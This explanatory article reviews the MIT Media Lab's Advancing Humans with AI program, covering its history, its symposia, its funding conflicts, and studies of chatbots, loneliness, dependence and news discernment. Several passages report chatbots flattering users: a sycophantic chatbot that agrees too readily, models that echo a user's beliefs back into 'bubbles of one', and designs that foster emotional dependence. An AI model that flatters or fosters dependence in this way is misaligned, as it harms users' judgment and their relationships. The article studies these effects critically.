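# Pattie Maes and the MIT Media Lab's Advancing Humans with AI program

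## What the AHA program is and the idea behind it

Advancing Humans with AI (AHA) is a research program at the MIT Media Lab. Its researchers study how AI affects the people who use it, and they build AI systems intended to help people flourish. Flourishing means living well overall, which includes health, relationships, learning, purpose and agency (the capacity to form one's own judgments and act on them) as well as feeling good. The lab launched the program on April 10, 2025, with a one-day symposium. Pattie Maes, a professor of media arts and sciences, leads it with Pat Pataranutaporn, her former doctoral student. The program's home page, *Advancing Humans with AI (AHA)*, lists thirteen other Media Lab faculty and researchers among its leadership, including Cynthia Breazeal, who directs the Personal Robots group, and Tod Machover, who directs Opera of the Future.

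Maes describes AI as "a human design problem" as well as an engineering one. Developers test whether a model is accurate, efficient, safe and unbiased, but a model could pass all those tests and still leave its users lonelier, less skilled or too trusting. Detecting those effects requires studying the people who use it.

### Maes and intelligence augmentation

Maes came to MIT from Belgium and made her name with software agents, which carry out tasks for a person without waiting for a command at each step. In the early 1990s, users had to click or choose from a menu for nearly everything a computer did. Maes thought this would become unworkable as online services multiplied. In a 1994 article, excerpted in Elon University's collection of predictions, she predicted that the computer would become "an intelligent, active and personalized collaborator".

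MIT News' *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers* describes several agents that her group had running by 1995. Maxims watched how a user handled email and, after enough examples, suggested what to do with each new message. HOMR recommended music by comparing a user's survey answers with everyone else's and suggesting the favorites of the people with the most similar taste. This technique, collaborative filtering, helped lay the foundations of today's online services, according to MIT News' *Pattie Maes receives ACM SIGCHI Lifetime Research Award* (2025). SIGCHI is the Association for Computing Machinery's group for human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them.

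The history of collaborative filtering explains a good deal about AHA. In a podcast interview, Masters of Scale's *What humans get (and don't get) from AI*, Maes recalled that her team foresaw people getting stuck with more of what they already liked. The team recommended that such systems also show users how unusual their taste was and offer them things outside it. Companies that depended on advertising instead had a reason to serve whatever people would click on. Maes concluded that a company's business model ultimately decides how people use a technology, whatever its inventors intended. She fears that chatbots will create something worse, "bubbles of one", in which a user and a model keep repeating the same beliefs back to each other.

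As an alternative to ever more capable machines, Maes has argued for decades for intelligence augmentation, or "IA", which means using computers to extend what people can do instead of building machines to replace them. Her Media Lab group, Fluid Interfaces, builds prototypes based on this principle. One is a tutor that responds to students with questions instead of giving them a finished answer. Another is Memoro, which Sullivan describes in *Rather than Simply Making Machines Smarter* as a memory aid worn around the ear. With permission, it records conversations so that an elderly wearer can later ask what the doctor said. Ten residents of a senior living facility tried it for two weeks, and Maes says they found it useful.

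The line between augmenting people and replacing them is less clear than the slogan implies. Memoro does some of its wearer's remembering. The agents of the 1990s also did work for people, and in 1995 Maes hoped they would leave people feeling "more in control", in a remark that Elon University also preserves. Thirty years later she worries about students who delegate their homework and their thinking to a chatbot. The two positions are consistent if what matters is the person's goal, since people sort email just to get it done but students write essays to learn to write. But people use the same chatbot for both purposes, and a designer often cannot know which one a user has in mind.

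### Cyborg psychology

Pataranutaporn gave the program a research method, which he named cyborg psychology. *Cyborg Psychology* (2024), the dissertation he wrote under Maes, proposes a field that studies how AI systems influence human psychological processes and uses the results to design better systems. The word "cyborg" comes from Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline, who used it for humans integrated with machines. Pataranutaporn was a postdoctoral researcher when AHA began and is now an assistant professor who directs a Media Lab research group also called Cyborg Psychology.

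The central claim is that people and AI shape each other in ways that are "dynamic and often unpredictable". In Maes's example, a user tells a chatbot that they may be special. The chatbot often agrees, the user grows more confident, and the user's next message prompts stronger agreement. A researcher who examined only the user's psychology or only the model's behavior would not predict this outcome. The dissertation covers motivation, critical thinking, self-reflection, confidence, beliefs and biases. The MIT Media Lab's project page *Cyborg Psychology* describes the procedure in four steps. Researchers pick one domain of flourishing, search the psychological literature for a relevant finding, design an AI system around it, and test the system on people and revise it.

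The research group's page, MIT Media Lab's *Cyborg Psychology*, lists three themes: minds shaped by machines, made in machines and merged with machines. The page does not define them. The group's projects suggest that the first theme covers work on emotional dependence and on false memories that people acquire from AI, while the second covers simulations of particular people, which the group calls "digital twins". Interfaces that support a person's reasoning as it happens come closest to the third.

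### Future You, one system step by step

Future You is an example of the procedure. Its users, aged 18 to 30, chat with a simulation of themselves at 60. It builds on the psychological finding that people who feel more connected to their future selves tend to save more, do better in their studies and report better mental health. Psychologists call this sense of connection future self-continuity. Earlier attempts to strengthen it used letter-writing, which takes imagination, or virtual reality, which requires a headset.

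In the system described in *Future You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2024), the user answers questions about their present life, including the people who matter most to them, a turning point and a low point, and then about the career, finances, family and daily life they would like at 60. They also upload a portrait, and an image-editing model adds wrinkles and white hair. The software puts the answers into a template that presents the user as a 60-year-old who has succeeded in the career they named. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, expands each answer into a memory. For instance, it turned one user's wish to teach high school biology in Boston into a retired teacher's story about helping a struggling student to pass. The software joins these memories into a backstory that the model draws on in conversation. One of the opening prompts has the character mention that the future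 might turn out differently, but the biography otherwise largely presents the user's wishes as having come true.

The researchers recruited 400 people and analyzed data from 344, whom they had randomly assigned to four groups. One group used Future You, and another chatted with a generic virtual assistant. The third group filled in the autobiographical questionnaire without chatting, and the fourth completed only the surveys before and after. The table gives the average change on seven-point scales.

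| Measure | Future You (73 people) | Generic chatbot (103) | Questionnaire (76) | Surveys only (92) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future self-continuity | +0.42 | +0.06 | +0.22 | 0.00 |
| Anxiety | −0.68 | −0.12 | −0.04 | +0.21 |
| Negative emotion overall | −0.63 | −0.38 | −0.07 | +0.07 |
| Agency toward goals | +0.10 | +0.20 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| Optimism | +0.24 | +0.26 | +0.14 | +0.09 |

The most solid result was for future self-continuity, where Future You beat all three comparison groups. On anxiety, it beat the two groups that had no conversation, but its advantage over the generic chatbot fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059, where the usual threshold is 0.05), so some of the relief may come from chatting with any friendly program. There were no significant effects on optimism, self-esteem, self-reflection or consideration of the future. On agency, the only significant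 difference was between the generic chatbot and the surveys-only group. The agency scale measures a person's drive toward their goals, which is narrower than the program's sense of agency, but the result is still awkward for a system whose designers hope to make people "their own agents of change".

These results all come from questionnaires answered right after a single session, so they cannot show whether anyone saved more or felt calmer a week later. The group sizes also call for some caution. If random assignment filled the groups about equally, then exclusions for technical problems and failed attention checks removed the most people from the Future You group, and those who stayed may have been the ones it suited. The statistics for the anxiety test also imply 380 participants, while MIT Media Lab's project page, *Future You*, gives 188. The same page reports more than 60,000 users in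 190 countries, which is evidence that the tool appeals to people but not that it helps them.

In a second experiment, reported in *Future You*, Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the system on Claude 4, a newer model from Anthropic, and divided 92 adults among a text chat, a clone of their own voice, a talking avatar of their aged face, and a neutral voice as the control. The first three versions all raised future self-continuity relative to the control, by 0.60 to 0.76 points, but none differed significantly from it on anxiety, any other emotion or hope. The abstract reports better emotional well-being "compared to control", but that claim rests on changes within each group. The study did not reproduce the earlier result on anxiety, but it does not refute it either, because with 23 people per group it could easily have missed a modest effect.

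The best predictor of a gain in continuity was how persuasive a participant found the conversation (a correlation of 0.39). Albrecht and colleagues acknowledge that a persuasive simulation may help people explore who they want to be, or may instead write the story for them. In Popular Science's *I spoke to a 60-year-old AI version of myself*, for example, a reporter asked the simulated self about regrets. It produced a story in which the reporter had neglected their mother to finish a first book, and she had died before the book was published.

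### What the term adds to existing research

Most of what Pataranutaporn calls cyborg psychology has a longer history. The dissertation draws on human-computer interaction, psychology and behavioral science, and an older field, cyberpsychology, already studies how people think and behave around digital technology. According to the New Jersey Institute of Technology's summary of her 2020 overview, the psychologist Julie Ancis counted AI among cyberpsychology's five main areas and stressed that people and systems continually influence each other, which is close to cyborg psychology's central claim.

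The methods are also familiar. Researchers tested Future You in a randomized experiment with standard questionnaires, much as they would test a letter-writing exercise. The experiment tested only half of the central claim, because they measured how the conversation affected the person but not how the person changed the AI's behavior during it. For now the term describes an agenda more than a distinct science, but it does bring the study of harm and the design of remedies into one program, and it directs attention to effects that older software could hardly produce, such as attachment to a conversational partner.

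### The agenda

The MIT Media Lab divides AHA's work into three activities, which it calls investigate, invent and inspire. "Investigate" means studying how AI affects thinking, emotion and social life, and "invent" means building systems that help people thrive. On the program page, "inspire" means getting industry and policymakers to apply the research; in the launch announcement, it meant imagining possible futures through new AI experiences. The three activities span six research areas: comprehension and agency, physical and mental wellbeing, curiosity and learning, creativity and expression, sense of purpose, and healthy social lives.

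The six areas serve as a contestable working definition of flourishing. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) sort philosophers' accounts of the good life into four families. Hedonic theories count pleasure and satisfaction. Conative theories count the fulfillment of a person's desires, including the desires they would like to have. Objective list theories hold that some things, such as close relationships, are good for people whether or not they want them. Perfectionist theories focus on virtue and the exercise of human capacities. AHA's areas read most like an objective list, and someone has to decide what belongs on it. For example, a person who happily lets AI do all their writing does badly on creativity, even if their life is going well by their own standards.

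Including agency in the list eases the problem but doesn't remove it, because agency can conflict with the other items. A system that persuades people to care about their future may improve their lives while weakening their control over them. Laukkonen and colleagues use consent as the test. In their view, users may authorize a system to hold them to their own higher goals, but it is paternalistic for a developer to set those goals for them. This seems like the right test, though it is hard to apply to someone who agrees to a chat and cannot foresee how persuasive it will be.

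The program also announced three large projects: an Atlas of Human-AI Interaction, which maps published findings; benchmarks for flourishing, which led to ImpactBench in October 2026; and a Global Observatory. The Observatory has the least to show. Its two-sentence public page, MIT Media Lab's *Global Observatory for Human Impact of AI*, describes a project that monitors the effects of AI adoption across cultures, including over-reliance and loss of agency, and serves as a central place to share data. The page is written in the present tense but gives no data, method or list of countries.

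The nearest thing to such monitoring is a pilot survey of 1,000 people outlined in MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing*. It relates the use of different kinds of AI, such as coding assistants and companions, to validated measures of flourishing. A single survey could show, for example, that heavy users of companions are doing worse, but not whether the companions are the cause. An observatory would have to ask the same questions repeatedly and in many countries.

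### Was there a gap to fill?

The Media Lab justifies the program partly by pointing to a gap in existing work. On the program page, it acknowledges that nonprofits work on AI ethics, AI safety and open models, but says that, to its knowledge, "there is no significant effort dedicated to understanding" AI's impact on people's social, emotional and intellectual wellbeing.

That claim is not literally true, and some of the best evidence against it comes from AHA. In September 2025 Maes moderated a seminar on chatbots and children. Alma Mater's *Designing AI to Help Children Flourish* reports that the speakers came from Harvard's Human Flourishing Program and from two centers at the University of Southern California that study technology and human behavior. A month later the program gathered 80 experts from more than 40 institutions to work on benchmarks, according to MIT Media Lab's *Towards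 Open Benchmarks for Human Flourishing with AI*. MIT Media Lab's *AI for Human Flourishing Ecosystem Map*, which the program has since produced, shows organizations around the world that work on AI and flourishing. The developers had not entirely ignored the question either, since Maes's team ran its month-long study of about a thousand chatbot users with OpenAI. Within weeks of the launch, a columnist in the Catalan newspaper Ara welcomed the growing number of such research projects.

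*Positive Alignment*, which appeared in May 2026, shows how far the interest had spread. Seven of its sixteen authors list Google DeepMind as an affiliation, one lists OpenAI and one Anthropic, and others belong to an Oxford center that studies flourishing. The paper proposes that developers treat human flourishing as a technical target at every stage of building a model, from choosing training data to evaluation. A paper by employees does not commit their companies to anything, but this one suggests that the industry is not leaving the subject to others.

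The same paper supports a weaker version of the claim. Laukkonen and colleagues agree that alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, has concentrated on preventing harm. They write that benchmarks for positive outcomes "are only beginning to emerge", and that existing ones, such as the 2025 Flourishing AI Benchmark, mostly score a model's answer to a single question. Such a score cannot show whether months of use build a person's skills or create dependence. To find that out, they call for studies that follow users over time, and one of their two examples is the study that Maes's team ran with OpenAI. The launch announcement's claim, that "far less attention" went to people's responses than to technical capability, is more careful than the program page's and holds up.

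## The launch symposium, the partners and the funders

The launch symposium on April 10, 2025, was a day of panels titled "Can we design AI to support human flourishing?" Only invited guests could attend in person, but the lab streamed the event online. MIT Media Lab's *AHA Symposium 2025* (2025) argues that AI researchers concentrate "almost solely" on improving their models, including the models' safety, and on reaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The organizers wanted the speakers to debate which human outcomes designers should aim for, and their suggestions included agency, meaning, independence, understanding and connectedness.

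The organizers offered the history of social media as a warning. They wrote that its developers meant to strengthen social connections, but that widespread use had "unanticipated consequences", including polarization, loneliness, anxiety, depression and a loss of privacy.

The word "unanticipated" fits poorly with Maes's recollection that her team foresaw a harm of recommendation systems in the 1990s, when companies had little reason to act on the warning. If that history is the better guide, researchers will not prevent the harms of chatbots just by predicting them. They will also need some influence over the companies that profit from a harmful design. The comparison with social networks is also limited because people use those networks to reach other people, whereas chatbot users talk to the chatbot itself. Evidence about social networks is therefore little help in judging how chatbots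 affect loneliness.

After an opening panel on flourishing in general, each session dealt with one part of life.

| Session | Subject | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Opening panel | What it means to flourish in the age of AI | Arianna Huffington (co-founder of HuffPost, head of Thrive Global), Douglas Rushkoff (City University of New York, author of *Team Human*), Tristan Harris (Center for Humane Technology) |
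| Interior life | Personal growth and emotional wellbeing | Sherry Turkle (MIT), Sandhini Agarwal (OpenAI), Rosalind Picard (Media Lab) |
| Social life | Relationships and the spread of information | David Rand (MIT), Mor Naaman (Cornell Tech), Jonnie Penn (Cambridge) |
| Vocational life | Professional fulfillment and the future of work | Isabella Loaiza (MIT), Jaime Teevan (Microsoft), Brendan McCord (Cosmos Institute) |
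| Cerebral life | Learning and intellectual growth | Howard Gardner (Harvard), Pat Yongpradit (Code.org), Mitchel Resnick (Media Lab) |
| Creative life | Self-expression and meaningful experiences | Tod Machover (Media Lab) in conversation with Jaron Lanier (Microsoft) |

Three of the seventeen speakers (Agarwal, Teevan and Lanier) worked for companies that build or sell AI, and six worked at MIT. Before each of the five themed sessions, Media Lab researchers presented short "research provocations" from their own work.

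### Huffington and Turkle on machines that never judge

Huffington and Turkle disagreed about whether people benefit from confiding in a machine. Gardner (2025) called their exchange a debate in *Five Minds…Rethinking Education in the Era of AI General Intelligence*, although they spoke in separate sessions. He recalled Huffington arguing that people benefit from interacting with congenial digital avatars. In his account, Turkle, a clinical psychologist who has long studied people's attachment to technology, responded that people need to deal with others who challenge them and make them uncomfortable.

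Tracey Follows gave a fuller account in Forbes, which the speakers' agency Connect Speakers Bureau has reposted as *The Human Cost Of Talking To Machines*. Huffington praised AI's potential as a nonjudgmental "GPS for the soul". Turkle began by observing that people respond emotionally to anything that seems like a person, even when they know it isn't one and the chatbot tells them so. She argued that a chatbot that claims to understand people is performing empathy, and that those who accept the performance come to expect less from real relationships and miss the "internal work" of loving someone. She gave the example of grief, in which mourners have to take the person they have lost into themselves. An avatar of a dead relative might keep them from ever saying goodbye.

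Turkle worried most about children, who learn empathy through unpredictable relationships with other people. A companion that always listens and never disagrees would teach them that relationships take no effort. "Children should not be the consumers of relational AI," she said. She told developers, "Don't make products that pretend to be a person."

The article by Follows mixes quotation with interpretation, so some of the reasoning may be the reporter's. But Turkle (2025) linked to it two days after the symposium, in a post thanking the organizers for "a day of great conversations".

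The strength of Turkle's argument depends partly on what the chatbot replaces. A person who confides in it instead of a friend may lose a good deal. For someone awake at 2 a.m. with nobody to call, the alternative is being alone, and Huffington's case looks better. Turkle would probably not concede this. Both speakers thought that people had become desperate to avoid solitude, which Turkle explained by saying "we don't believe there's anyone interesting in there to know about". In her view, the person awake at night is using the machine to avoid themselves. The two therefore disagree about the value of solitude as well as about what chatbots do.

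Turkle also said that research on these effects relies mostly on behavioral measures, which neglect a person's inner life. The user of an AI therapist, she said, might learn only "to perform the behavior of doing better". She added that a person's first three weeks with a chatbot may not be the best guide to how it will change them over time.

Both criticisms apply to the program's own work. The Future You study, in which people talked to a simulated older self, questioned them right after a single session. Future You also gives software a human face and a life story, so Turkle's advice, taken literally, would rule it out. One could reply that users know they are talking to a simulation, but she doubts that knowing this protects anyone. Longer studies could test her point about time. Her point about inner life is harder to assess, because if neither behavior nor people's own reports count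 as evidence of inner change, it is unclear what could prove her wrong.

### Lanier on who AI is for

An attendee recorded part of Lanier's argument in *Who's AI For, Anyway?*, a piece in the newsletter The Augmented Human. Lanier said that anyone who designs AI to benefit people must first believe that people are special enough to benefit, and he called this belief "a faith" that nobody can derive from science. Over lunch, an engineer from Google DeepMind took a different view, telling the attendee, "We design for the user, not the human race."

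Lanier is right that no experiment can prove that loneliness matters. An experiment can only show whether a chatbot increases it. But few people who build AI would deny that human beings matter, so this faith settles few design questions. The engineer's remark is only one person's opinion, but it points to a more practical dispute. A product can give its users what they ask for and still harm them later, or harm other people, for instance by helping someone write convincing falsehoods. An experiment like the one on Future You measures only the person in the conversation, so it could detect later harm to that person if it ran long enough, but it would miss harm to others.

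### What followed

The program continued the discussion in an online seminar. It meets on the first and third Thursdays of each month and posts its recordings on YouTube, according to MIT Media Lab's *AHA Seminar Series*. Some speakers have proposed specific policies. MIT Media Lab's *AHA Speaker Series* (2025) outlines a September 2025 session on children, where Ron Ivey of Harvard's Human Flourishing Program called for a global task force under the G20, the group of major economies. The task force would develop a way of designing chatbots that supports children's relationships with other people, turn it into international technical standards, and have independent third parties test whether products comply. Other speakers come from the industry. MIT Media Lab's *AHA Seminar* (2026) announced an August 2026 session on the psychological influence of chatbots, most of which Microsoft researchers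 gave.

The program also makes small grants. MIT Media Lab's *AHA Micro Grant* offers $5,000 to $10,000 for scientific or artistic projects on AI and flourishing, and possibly more for projects that join several research groups. Applicants submit one or two pages, and reviewers look for likely impact, a connection to AHA's mission and a "Media Lab style". Only Media Lab researchers may apply, so the grants spread the subject within the lab without bringing in outsiders who might question its approach.

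Children were also the theme of the second symposium, "Raised by AI?", on April 28, 2026. Its question, according to MIT Media Lab's *AHA Symposium 2026* (2026), was how the first generation to grow up with AI can thrive. The lab again invited the audience and offered the public a free livestream. During the event Rana el Kaliouby recorded a podcast episode, Pioneers of AI's *What it means to be raised by AI*, about guardrails and regulation with Kevin Esvelt and Max Tegmark, two professors known for their work on AI safety. A year earlier the organizers had treated safety as something AI developers were already working on and presented human outcomes as the neglected subject. The two are hard to separate for children, since a chatbot that responds badly to a suicidal teenager fails on both safety and human outcomes.

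### Who pays and who takes part

Media Lab member companies pay for part of the program. In return, they get access to all of AHA's activities and research, and the lab encourages them to become more closely involved. The program's public and member activities are closely linked. The second symposium, "Raised by AI?", was one half of the lab's spring gathering for members, according to MIT Media Lab's *Spring Member Event 2026* (2026).

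Other companies, foundations and individuals can support AHA in several ways, and these give donors different amounts of control:

- An unrestricted gift supports the program as a whole. The program's leaders and an advisory council decide how to spend it.
- A donor who pays for a student fellowship can choose the research area, such as mental health or creativity.
- A donor who sponsors a focused project can choose a specific study and collaborate on it with the researchers. The two sides agree on a statement of work and a list of deliverables.

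The lab also invites donors to endow professorships. It advertises "empowering supporters to direct some of the research" as a benefit. In describing these routes, the lab does not say how much donors have given or who may see or delay a study's results.

Three outside organizations have had prominent roles. OpenAI partnered with the lab on research for the month-long trial of chatbot use. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization founded by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, supported the October 2025 workshop on benchmarks. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* acknowledges that Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, supported ImpactBench, the test that grew out of the workshop.

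The lab's main academic partners on ImpactBench are the Neely Center at the University of Southern California's business school, the University of California, Berkeley, and the Psychology of Technology Institute. These partners have people in common. Nathanael Fast directs the Neely Center and co-directs the institute. Ravi Iyer, who previously led research and product teams at Facebook, is the center's research director and helps manage the institute. Juliana Schroeder belongs to both Berkeley and the institute. Fast and Iyer also took part in Ivey's seminar, and the ImpactBench team later built a test of the general kind Ivey had called for. Other contributors, including researchers at the RAND Corporation and a physician at the University of Michigan, supplied benchmarks or advice.

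### How independent is the research?

AHA's researchers assess products whose makers help to pay for the work or carry it out. This conflict of interest is clearest in the trial with OpenAI, which collaborated on a study of its own chatbot and had a commercial interest in the result. Google.org's support for ImpactBench creates a conflict whichever models the team tests, because the team must either grade models from Google, the funder's parent company, or grade only those of Google's rivals. In its announcement, the MIT Media Lab names models including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, but none of Google's.

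A sponsor can influence research without falsifying anything, by choosing which studies to fund. It can pay for a study of how chatbots help people learn but not one on how they keep people talking. Even if the research is honest, the published record would still favor the sponsor's interests. Projects that donors choose are the most exposed to this problem, and unrestricted gifts are the least exposed. Membership falls in between, since members do not choose the studies but the lab has a reason to retain its members.

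Working with the companies still has advantages. A developer can give researchers usage records and control over a model's settings that outsiders rarely get. Without that help, researchers can recruit volunteers and test public products, but they have difficulty learning how millions of people use a chatbot. The program also aims to change what companies build, which is easier if their staff take part. On a launch panel with an OpenAI team leader, Turkle told developers not to make products that pretend to be people. The program's research has also affected the industry. By the lab's account, its work on companion chatbots helped inspire California's Senate Bill 243. This is evidence that sponsors have not silenced criticism, but it doesn't rule out that researchers avoided proposing studies sponsors would dislike.

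The lab publishes ImpactBench's methods, the definition of each behavior it tests, the full conversations, and the judge model's verdicts with the reasons for them, so a skeptic can reread a conversation and dispute the score. This is a strong safeguard against biased grading, and it works because the users are simulated. Researchers cannot release real people's private conversations so freely, so outsiders have a harder time checking a study like the one with OpenAI, where the company's interest is most direct.

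Readers also can't tell from open transcripts why the team chose to test some behaviors and not others. ImpactBench reduces the risk of a biased choice by letting outside clinicians, teachers and other experts propose new behaviors, although the team still decides how to turn each proposal into a test. For studies of real people, the lab could publish who paid for each collaboration and how much, who controlled the data, and whether the sponsor could review or delay the paper.

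## What the program's studies found about people who use AI

Most of the program's evidence about chatbots and loneliness comes from a trial its researchers ran with OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked adults in the United States to talk to ChatGPT, using the GPT-4o model, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They analyzed data from the 981 people who completed the study.

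The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three modes and one of three kinds of conversation, which made nine conditions. The modes were text, a neutral, professional voice, and an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. Some participants could talk about anything, some received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and the rest received an impersonal topic each day, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

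The team measured the outcomes with four questionnaires. Loneliness meant feeling isolated, whatever a person's social life, and socialization meant contact with family and friends. Emotional dependence meant that people felt they needed the chatbot and were distressed at being separated from it. The team adapted those questions from a scale about dependence on other people. Problematic use meant excessive or compulsive use that harms the user. Participants first answered the questions on dependence and problematic use after a week with the chatbot. Their average scores were 1.45 and 1.20 on scales that start at 1, so most people reported very little of either.

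### Voice, text and topic

The trial assigned chatbots at random, so differences between the conditions are its best evidence of cause and effect. These differences were small. Compared with text users who chatted for the same length of time, people with the neutral voice ended up 0.04 points less lonely and 0.07 points less dependent, while people with the engaging voice ended up 0.03 points less lonely and 0.11 points less dependent. Discussing personal topics left people 0.03 points lonelier but 0.06 points less dependent than open conversation did.

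Some of these differences may be noise. The main regression table lists 981 participants but 4,896 degrees of freedom, when the second number should be slightly smaller than the first. Five surveys from each of 981 people make 4,905 answers, so the analysis apparently counted everyone five times. That would make the margins of error too narrow by a factor of about 2.2. With wider margins, the engaging voice's advantage on dependence would remain significant, but neither voice's advantage on loneliness would. The paper also has a model of the weekly scores that accounts for repeated answers from the same person, which shows no significant difference between voice and text on any outcome.

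Voice users chatted for longer than text users, averaging 5.6 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one, compared with 4.4 for text. If a pleasant voice does harm by keeping people talking, comparing people who chatted "for the same length of time" will not show that harm.

Still, the trial provides no evidence that a more humanlike voice makes people more dependent. Fang and colleagues used a language model to classify the messages, and it labeled 47% of the text chatbot's replies as empathetic, against 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. Text users also revealed more about themselves, and the text chatbot "disclosed" about as much in return. This fits the idea behind cyborg psychology, although the analysis cannot show whether the user or the model led. The trial also does not refute Turkle's advice against products that pretend to be people,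 because a chatbot that shows empathy in nearly half of its replies already does some of what she objects to.

### What ten more minutes a day predicts

People who spent more time with the chatbot finished the month lonelier, more dependent on it and with less contact with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for where each person had started. This was the result that newspapers reported.

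The researchers converted daily use into standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ, before running the regressions. The loneliness coefficient of 0.034 is therefore the difference associated with one standard deviation of extra use. The paper's comparisons between groups imply a standard deviation of about 2.7 minutes, so ten extra minutes is about 3.7 standard deviations and goes with a difference of 0.13 points of loneliness (3.7 × 0.034). Reading the coefficient as a per-minute figure, as a label in one of the supplementary tables suggests, would wrongly give 0.34 points.

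| Outcome and scale | Average at first measurement | Change per standard deviation of use | Estimated change for ten more minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | 2.22 | +0.034 | +0.13 |
| Socialization (0–5) | 3.23 | −0.054 | −0.20 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | 1.45 | +0.106 | +0.39 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | 1.20 | +0.040 | +0.15 |

The 0.13 points for loneliness is about a sixth of the normal spread between participants, while the 0.39 points for dependence is about half, so the trial is better evidence about heavy use's link with dependence than with loneliness. All four links would remain statistically significant with the wider margins of error. But when the researchers added dozens of personal traits and opinions about the chatbot to the model, the link with loneliness shrank to 0.01 and was no longer significant, while the other three stayed significant.

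Ten extra minutes would also put a user well above most participants. The average was 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 27.7, so the estimate for a 15-minute user depends on a small number of people and assumes the relationship is linear.

These results don't show that the extra time caused the loneliness, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Adjusting for loneliness at the start accounts for people who were already lonely, but not for those who became lonelier during the study for another reason, such as a breakup, and then used ChatGPT more. A trial could test whether extra time causes loneliness by randomly assigning some people a daily limit.

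The average changes over the month are even harder to interpret. Loneliness and socialization each fell by about 0.02 points a week. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one, and Fang and colleagues suggest holidays and the season as possible causes. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) also criticize the lack of a comparison group in *Optimising for Flourishing*, a review from outside the program. They point to a later three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues that included a group without AI, but mainly compared a neutral chatbot with a sycophantic one, which flatters and agrees too readily. People who used the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their in-person contact.

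The trial enrolled 2,539 people and kept 981, partly because its rules excluded anyone who missed three days in a row or sent too few messages. The results describe people willing to chat every day for a month for $100, and provide little evidence about people who use chatbots occasionally.

### The link to California's chatbot law

California's Senate Bill 243, which the Media Lab credits partly to its own research, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, among other duties. State senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025, about two months before the OpenAI trial came out, so the trial cannot have prompted it, although it could have influenced later amendments. Earlier work is more likely to have prompted the bill, such as an August 2024 article in MIT Technology Review in which Pataranutaporn and Robert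 Mahari warned of "addictive intelligence".

The trial is at best indirect evidence for a law on companions, because it tested a general assistant and most participants had never used a companion product. Participants with more frequent past use of companions reported greater dependence on ChatGPT at the end. That is a reason to study companion users, but it could equally mean that people prone to dependence seek out companions.

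### Judging the news with and without help

In a second month-long study, the program's researchers tested whether AI help leaves people more capable after it ends. For *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), Rani, Danry, Maes and colleagues had 67 people judge whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. Each person attended three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, they judged four items alone, judged them again after discussing them with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone.

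The chatbot ran on GPT-4o with access to Google search. If a participant's first answer was wrong, the chatbot tried to persuade them of the right one, for up to nine rounds. If the first answer was right, the chatbot reinforced it. The researchers had first tested the system on 55 items and dropped the six it got wrong, so participants saw only items it had answered correctly in that test, which ordinary users can't count on.

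With the chatbot's help, accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. But in the test after the conversations, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. Nearly all of the drop came from people mistaking fake items for real ones.

The paper's abstract gives both figures as percentages, and Conner-Simons also wrote that participants became "15% worse" in *Your brain on AI*, an article for the Media Lab. But the analysis uses percentage points. If someone starts with 70 correct answers in 100, a fall of 15 points leaves 55, while a fall of 15 percent leaves about 60.

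More seriously, MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* dates the decline from "before the study started", but the 15-point figure compares two tests that both came after a conversation with the chatbot. The tests people took at the start of each session, before any help that day, are a better guide to lasting skill. On those, accuracy fell by 6.8 points over the month, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.127). The plausible range runs from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2, so a real decline is possible, but the study did not establish one. The study found no sign that people had learned to spot fakes, as the study's title states.

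One possible explanation for the decline within sessions is that participants came to rely on the chatbot and stopped looking closely once it was gone. They may also have been tired or bored by the end of a third 40-minute session, or the last set of fakes may have been harder. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group doing the same tasks without AI, which would have helped to separate these explanations. Some outside evidence favors reliance. *Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance* (Cramer, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Oxford, MIT and UCLA in which people struggled with math problems after losing an AI assistant they had used for about ten minutes. An effect that appears that quickly could also fade between sessions.

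The paper sorts participants into five types based on their written comments. It labels 14 people "dependency developers", who drifted into letting the AI do the work, and eight "growing skeptics", who pulled away from it. The paper illustrates both types with the same quote from one participant about having been "fairly passive", so this part deserves less weight.

### Does it help if the AI asks questions?

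Danry told MIT News that AI systems that "tell" encourage reliance, while those that "ask" are better at getting people to learn. Maes's group has built its tutor on that principle.

This study offers only weak support for it. Rani and colleagues had a language model label each conversation for 21 strategies, then correlated the strategies with accuracy on fake items. Guiding questions correlated with better unaided judgment afterwards (0.29, p = 0.047) but slightly worse judgment during the conversation. Probing a person's reasoning over several messages, which MIT News also presents as helpful, had a weaker correlation of 0.19. Asking people how confident they were, which is also a question, correlated with worse judgment afterwards (−0.42). With so many strategies and outcomes, a few correlations would pass the usual significance threshold by chance.

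It is also unclear whether the guiding questions improved people's judgment. They correlated more strongly with how well people judged items before talking to the chatbot (0.46) than with how well they did afterwards. Rani and colleagues read this as a sign of learning across the month. But the chatbot responded differently to people who were right and people who were wrong, so it may have asked good judges more questions. Testing these explanations would require an experiment that randomly assigns people to a chatbot that asks guiding questions or one that gives answers.

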